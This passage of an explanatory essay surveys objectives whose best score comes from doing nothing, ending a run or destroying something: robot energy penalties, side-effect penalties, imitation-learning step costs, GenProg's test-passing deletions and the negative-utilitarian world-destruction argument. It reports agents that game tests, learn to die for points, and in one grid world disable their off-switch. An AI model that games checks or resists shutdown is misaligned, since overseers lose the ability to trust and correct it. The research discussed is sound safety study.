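The robot without a terrain map walked too little for its cost of transport to be meaningful. It had the same reward as the complete version, so a weight that makes one robot walk can leave another almost motionless. The walking example suggests why this happens. If the fixed cost of walking rises from 4 to 9, the threshold weight rises from 4 to 6, and a robot with a weight of 5 goes from walking to standing. Walking blind over rough ground probably has a higher cost and earns less reward. This would fit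 the hypothesis of Kordos and colleagues that a map allows the robot to use extra energy only where the terrain requires it.

They also raised the energy weight gradually over the first 12,000 rounds of training. This way the robot can learn to walk before the energy penalty becomes large, similar to how STOKE and CUDA-L1 search for correct programs before fast ones.

Kordos and colleagues argue that simple penalties are not enough to enforce the hardware limits, but their figures support a weaker claim. The version with weighted penalties broke a limit in 1.9 per cent of steps, against 0.5 per cent with constraints, and was nearly as good in other respects. They tried only three weights, and one produced a stable trot. The constraints weren't strictly hard, because breaking a limit only reduced the reward for that step and the steps after it, in proportion to the size of the violation.

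### Energy as the constraint

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a 70-centimetre humanoid robot, with walking as the objective and energy as a constraint. At a commanded speed of 0.1 metres per second, the energy limit was 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. Another constraint required the robot's left and right sides to move symmetrically.

They also tried nine fixed weights on energy, from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights did not reduce energy use, and high weights made the robot unstable and prone to falling. The Lagrangian method kept the robot upright at the 60-joule limit. On the real robot, the controller trained with this method used less than half the energy of the one trained with a fixed weight.

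A fixed weight also worked when it applied only to energy above the limit. In the same comparison, a method called P3O used a weight of 1 on each violation and met both constraints with similar energy use, though it took longer to train. The weights that failed applied to all the energy the robot used. In the earlier comparison of methods, too, applying the weight only to the violation removed much of the difficulty.

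The energy limit also had to be tuned. Huang and colleagues started from the energy use of the robot trained with a fixed weight and lowered the limit in steps, which took around four hours for each limit. This search is easier to interpret than one over weights because the limit is in joules.

A motionless robot meets any energy limit, just as an empty network meets any latency limit in network search, so the protection against standing still has to come from the reward for walking. That reward is weak at low commanded speeds. The term for matching the commanded speed is proportional to e^(−10d²), where d is the speed error in metres per second, so at a command of 0.1 m/s a motionless robot still gets 90 per cent of the full reward for speed. It probably loses more by not lifting its feet, because other terms reward lifting them. BRUCE did follow its speed commands in simulation, so the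 weakness didn't cause a failure here.

### Constraints without the task

In another experiment, constraints on behaviour did lead to an empty design. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained video game characters. The objective was to reach a goal, and the constraints limited how the characters could behave on the way. For example, they had to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time and stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time.

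They first put these requirements into the reward as soft terms and tried seven weights for each, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, several of the seven weights worked. With the marker and lava requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations gave a character that met both requirements and reached the goal reliably. When they added a requirement not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

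Roy and colleagues then used the Lagrangian method, which worked well with one requirement at a time. With five requirements at once, the character met all of them but failed to reach the goal. They describe this as a trivial behaviour that is hard to leave without breaking a constraint.

The cause was partly technical. To keep training stable, the method scaled the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight added up to 1. Reaching the goal was the only requirement without a constraint, so it had almost no weight while the character was struggling to meet the five constraints.

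Adding a constraint that the character must reach the goal in 99 per cent of attempts solved the problem. Training was fastest when the multiplier for this constraint also raised the weight on the main reward, which gives credit for each step towards the goal. The success constraint alone gives credit only when the character arrives. The approach also worked with four behavioural constraints on a much larger map.

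The comparison with weights is imperfect because each combination of weights got 3 million training steps, while the run with five constraints got 10 million. Some combinations might have worked with longer training. But the 343 runs together used about a billion steps, roughly a hundred times as many as one constrained run. The search also covered only a coarse grid of weights, and an engineer who adjusted the weights after each run might have needed far fewer runs.

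### Penalties on side effects

Some AI safety researchers treat the empty design, which is a failure in robot control, as a safe starting point. They worry that an agent pursuing its task will damage something important that the designer forgot to include in the reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a penalty to discourage such damage, called attainable utility preservation.

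The method gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. For each one, the agent estimates how much reward it could still collect if it devoted itself to that goal from now on. It compares this estimate after a proposed action with the estimate after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, and the reward becomes

task reward − λ × penalty / scale,

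where the scale is the sum of the estimates after doing nothing.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with estimates of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, lowers the first estimate to 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 16, so with the default λ of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.25 points (0.67 × 6/16).

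The auxiliary goals don't have to describe what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough in their tests. They argue that actions such as breaking equipment make many goals harder to achieve, so a penalty based on arbitrary goals tends to protect the designer's goals too.

Doing nothing never incurs a penalty. In the test environments where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, arrival ends the run and reduces all the auxiliary estimates to zero. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, so the net reward for arriving is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. If λ is above 1, the net reward is negative and doing nothing is optimal. This threshold is the same in every environment of this kind, so the designer knows in advance which weights will make the agent inactive.

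Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. A designer who sets the weight too high loses only the work the agent would have done. For a circuit or a walking robot, the designer wants the search to avoid the empty design, so there is little reason to start from it.

They tested the idea in five small grid worlds. The version that plans ahead with a perfect model avoided the side effect in all five at λ = 0.67. For example, it took a longer route so that it pushed the crate to the side, where it could still be moved back, and not down into the corner. It also left its off-switch alone, even though the designers would then shut it down before it reached its goal. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so an agent can't avoid it by protecting itself from shutdown.

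A simpler version without a model passed four of the tests but disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1. It looked only one step ahead, and the main effect of disabling the switch came later. In a simplified example with the tests' discount factor of 0.996, looking only one step ahead makes the penalty about 250 times too small.

This is a problem for the advice to lower λ gradually. In the off-switch test, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. A designer who started with an inactive agent and lowered λ until it completed the task would end up with the behaviour the penalty was meant to prevent. Lowering λ is safe only if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour and someone can tell the two apart.

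*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that changes while the agent runs. The method uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that adjust a threshold in response to observed errors, to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This resembles adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate instead of a weight, but the guarantee can cover only undesirable outcomes that the system detects.

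### When inaction causes harm

Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if nothing bad will happen without the agent's help. In one of the grid worlds, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will disappear at the end unless the agent rescues it. Rescuing the vase incurs a penalty because it changes the auxiliary estimates, while doing nothing incurs none. With a large enough λ, the agent lets the vase disappear.

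The choice of comparison also matters. If the agent compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, it keeps being penalised for the rescue as long as the vase survives. In this version of the test, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised for the rescue only once.

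Comparing the present with the starting state would count the loss of the vase as a change, but in a test where a pallet moves towards a person, an agent using this comparison blocked the pallet. Turner and colleagues count this as a failure because they don't want the agent to interfere with other people's work. If the pallet were about to injure the person, blocking it would be right. Neither comparison can distinguish these cases, because the penalty measures the size of a change and not whether it is good.

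Inaction can also be dangerous for a machine that is already moving. A walking robot that stops powering its joints will fall, and a car that stops steering may leave the road. A designer can instead measure the penalty relative to another baseline, such as bringing the car to a controlled stop. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* defines the penalty relative to a designated baseline action. But the designer then has to know which action is safe in each situation, and a controlled stop that is safe on an empty road may not be on a railway crossing.

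## Costs that make ending or destroying best

A robot whose cost function penalises only movement minimises its cost by standing still. If the function also penalises every second the task remains unfinished, standing still adds cost, and the robot may minimise its total cost by ending the run by any available means. This can happen whenever a cost accrues for as long as something exists or runs, because removing that thing stops the cost.

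Suppose an agent pays c per step until its run ends. It can reach its goal after T steps and collect a reward of G, or it can end the run at once, for example by driving off a ledge, and pay a penalty of D. Reaching the goal scores G − c·T and the ledge scores −D, so the agent does better by ending at once when

c·T > G + D.

With c = 1, G = 10, T = 30 and D = 5, reaching the goal scores −20 and driving off the ledge scores −5. Standing still until the 100-step limit scores −100, so doing nothing is now the worst option.

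The penalty for ending early is a soft term, and its threshold is c·T − G, which is 20 here. The threshold rises with T, so a penalty that works on short tasks can fail on long ones. At D = 5, the agent walks to a goal 12 steps away, for a score of −2, but chooses the ledge when the goal is 16 steps away. A fence along the ledge would be a hard constraint. The agent could then stop incurring the step cost early only by reaching the goal, so that cost would make it go there quickly.

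### Rewards that are negative at every step

Designers often add a step cost to encourage speed, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that some learning methods create one by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A classifier estimates the probability p that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward rises with p. Two common rewards are log p, which is never positive, and −log(1 − p), which is never negative. Many implementations give zero reward after a run ends.

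With log p as the reward, even perfect imitation has a cost. The classifier can't tell a perfect imitator from the expert, so p is 0.5 and each step has a cost of about 0.69 in natural logarithms. A fatal step that the expert would never take has a higher cost, but the agent incurs it only once. At p = 0.001 that cost is 6.9, about the same as ten steps of perfect imitation, so an agent with more than ten steps left does better by taking the fatal step. These numbers shift as the agent changes and the classifier retrains, but a reward that is never positive can't make survival worthwhile.

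Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents collapse in survival tasks when trained with this reward. A third reward, log p − log(1 − p), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the unskilled agent, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

The reward that is never negative has the opposite fault, as it can favour delaying the finish. In a three-state example, the expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns nothing for the step back but collects the reward for the first step twice. With Kostrikov and colleagues' values, this detour earns about 37 per cent more than copying the expert exactly.

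This bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained classifier to reward an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must keep hopping without falling. The classifier returned p = 0.5 for every action, so the agent earned the same positive reward at each step. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A moderate score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to imitate the expert.

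*DERAIL* (2020) provides two tasks that expose an algorithm's built-in bias toward ending a run early. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states or end the run early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with this bias does well in the −1 task and badly in the +1 task.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by treating the end of a run as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. Their method learns a reward for this state from the demonstrations, based on whether the expert's runs also end there. It therefore learns the formula's value of ending instead of fixing it at zero. They tested this on a robot arm that had to complete its tasks quickly. Without the correction, an agent using the reward that is never negative failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method soon learned to imitate them.

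*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that the correction does not distinguish between different endings. If a run ends either when a robot reaches the exit or when it falls down the stairs, both endings lead to the same final state, with the same learned reward. A practical drawback, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), is that users have to modify their environments to include the extra state.

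Even without a step cost, agents can learn to die if staying alive means giving up easier points. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this in the Atari game Road Runner, in which the player collects points while being chased by a coyote. Agents learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1, which makes them repeat part of it. They earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

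In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues penalised each death on Level 1 by far more than the agents' best total score, so dying could never be worthwhile. Deaths became much rarer, but their rate did not appear to be falling to zero. The researchers saw the same pattern with a different forbidden action in Pong and traced it to forgetting. The agent had to repeat the action from time to time to relearn that it was bad. Even when a penalty is large enough to make the right behaviour optimal, a learning agent may not keep to it.

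### Repairing a program by deleting the faulty feature

A failing test is another cost that can disappear along with the thing that causes it. GenProg, an automatic repair system, starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It changes the code at random, scores each version by how many tests it passes, and accepts a version that passes them all, called a patch. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 faults.

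Deleting code can get the best score even though this score doesn't reward shorter code. Suppose a feature causes one test to fail and k other tests need the feature to work. Deleting the feature may remove the failure but will break the k other tests. If k is zero, the damaged program passes every test. A single test of the feature's normal use would be enough to reject the deletion.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems. They counted a patch as a deletion if it had the same effect as removing one statement or block, or as adding one command that returns from a function or stops the program.

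| System | Patches examined | Passed all their tests | Correct | Deletions among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired only two of the 105 faults. (Another 36 of the 105 were not real faults, because the developers had deliberately changed what the program did.)

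Most of GenProg's patches did not pass the tests they were supposed to have passed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could crash the script that was testing it. GenProg's software recorded some of these crashes as passes.

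The deletions that did pass could be harmful. libtiff had an incorrect check for numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress ordinary files. Some deletions were more defensible, such as removing a check that had stopped a web server from starting if its settings file contained an unknown entry.

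Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the faults, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The stricter constraint ruled out the deletions, but GenProg found no correct patches to replace them.

One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have produced a correct patch. SPR, a later system, can express correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and only three of those patches are among the changes GenProg can make. The score also gave the search little guidance. For most faults only one test failed, so the original program scored one point less than a complete repair, and there were no scores in between to show progress.

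Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate searches had added. Kali found patches that passed all the tests for 27 faults, compared with 18 for GenProg and 27 for AE. Three of Kali's patches were correct, so deletion is sometimes the right fix. The researchers recommend using Kali's patches mainly to locate faults, since the deleted code is often the code that needs changing.

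Prophet, another later system, learns from human-written patches which candidates to try first. According to Qi and colleagues, it correctly repairs 14 of the 105 faults, seven times GenProg's total. The improvement came from information beyond the tests, since the tests alone could not distinguish a repair from a deletion.

### Minimising suffering by ending all life

Negative utilitarianism is the ethical theory that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Painlessly ending all life would reduce future suffering to zero, and in 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart used this as an objection to the theory. He argued that anyone who took the theory seriously would have to see a "benevolent world-exploder" as the saviour of mankind and the animals.

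Under the theory, G is zero in the step-cost formula because happiness doesn't count, and D is zero because a painless death adds no suffering. Ending at once is then best whenever any suffering lies ahead, however much happiness comes with it.

Counting happiness as well may not fix this. Traditional utilitarianism ranks acts by happiness minus suffering, and Knutsson (2019) argues in *The world destruction argument* that it has a similar problem, because it can recommend killing everyone and replacing them with beings whose total is higher. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

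| What happens | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present life continues | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All life ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New beings replace everyone | 150 | 90 | 60 |

A negative utilitarian would choose to end all life, since that leaves the least suffering. A traditional utilitarian would choose replacement, for much the same reason that the Road Runner agent gives up one life to start another. If the only options were replacement and letting present life continue, the negative utilitarian would keep present life, because it contains less suffering than its replacement would.

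Knutsson concludes that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. This only compares the two theories, so it doesn't defend either against a critic who thinks killing everyone would be wrong whatever the totals.

### Replies to the objection

Such a critic would make survival a hard constraint, for example through a rule against killing that no reduction in suffering can override. In *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), J. J. C. Smart similarly defended the philosopher Karl Popper, whose remarks had prompted the paper by Smart's brother, R. N. Smart. He argued that Popper was not a negative utilitarian in R. N. Smart's sense, because Popper held at least two other principles besides reducing suffering. R. N. Smart knew about these principles but thought that a sincere negative utilitarian should override them. A principle that enough suffering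 can override works as a soft term, so the protection it gives depends on its priority.

Some utilitarians apply the constraint to people's habits instead. They say that people usually get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating the effects of each act, so a good person would develop a character that rules out mass killing. Knutsson replies that this leaves the standard of right and wrong unchanged. The killing would still be the right act if it minimised suffering, even though a person with that character would refuse to do it. Similarly, the empty design would still have the best score even if the search could not propose it.

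In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. According to *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*, a forum post that quotes the abstract, his version aims to reduce the frustration of needs, including autonomy and freedom from suffering. If reducing one individual's frustration would increase another's, the theory gives no immediate verdict and requires a fuller ethical analysis. This rule is a provisional constraint that would presumably apply to killing people who want to live, but how well it protects them depends on that analysis.

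Other replies give survival a weight. Traditional utilitarianism does this indirectly, by counting the happiness that future life would contain, but the weight disappears if suffering outweighs happiness or if replacements would be happier. In a footnote, R. N. Smart mentions the possibility that conscious experience is so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, although he found the metaphysics of this idea odd. If conscious life had value of its own, ending even an unhappy life would have a cost, but enough suffering could still outweigh it.

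A negative utilitarian can also argue that killing everyone would not minimise suffering. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place. If all life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again, and nobody would be left to reduce suffering elsewhere. Knutsson lists these points and some on the other side, such as that extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering through space. He does not try to settle the matter.

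This reply depends on facts that could turn out otherwise, and it does not cover hypothetical cases. In one case Knutsson discusses, the world has become a paradise except for some mild, brief suffering. Negative utilitarianism still implies that it would be right to kill everyone there painlessly.

Finally, Knutsson argues that the conclusion is less objectionable than it sounds. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. He also thinks that no experience is positive in itself, so ending all life would destroy nothing of positive value. He acknowledges that this view rests on a basic judgement that others do not share.

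### What happens to anything the objective omits

Negative utilitarianism leaves happiness out of its score, and GenProg leaves out features that its tests don't cover. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result about such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world, but a machine maximises a score that includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

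Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer values the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The machine's score includes only revenue and engagement. The table adds a starting point and the assumption that no quantity can fall below zero.

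| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first because revenue and engagement started very low. As the machine continues optimising, its score keeps rising, but the designer's total falls below its starting value. The designer would have been better off with a weaker optimiser that stopped partway.

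Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could increase its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the score includes. For example, minimising area alone produces an empty design.

They also show that the designer's total falls without limit if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or worse overall. The second condition holds, for example, when further gains in an attribute are worth less and less relative to the resources they use. It fails if a unit of revenue always makes up for the well-being it displaces, because the designer then never loses by the exchange.

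The result covers only attributes that compete for resources. For example, minimising a circuit's area doesn't favour changing the order of the pins if the order doesn't affect the area. The result also covers only attributes missing from the score, not those included with a weight below the threshold.

The simplest remedy in the model is a hard constraint that keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. Then, if the machine's score matches the designer's preferences for the remaining attributes, any increase in the score benefits the designer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, because the omitted attributes may be numerous and unknown. Penalties on side effects are meant to approximate this constraint.

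They also consider a designer who revises the score at regular intervals. If the machine may destroy resources for tiny gains, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it never wastes resources, the designer can score the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and replace them as priorities change. This guarantees improvement until the most valuable attributes are equally worth increasing, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for the revisions to keep up.

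In the model, combining regular revision with the hard constraint leads to the best possible state. At each revision, the designer includes in the score only the attributes that are most and least worth increasing, and the machine holds all the others fixed. But the designer has to see how every attribute is changing, including those not in the score, and know how much each one matters. The machine must also leave the designer free to change its score or switch it off.
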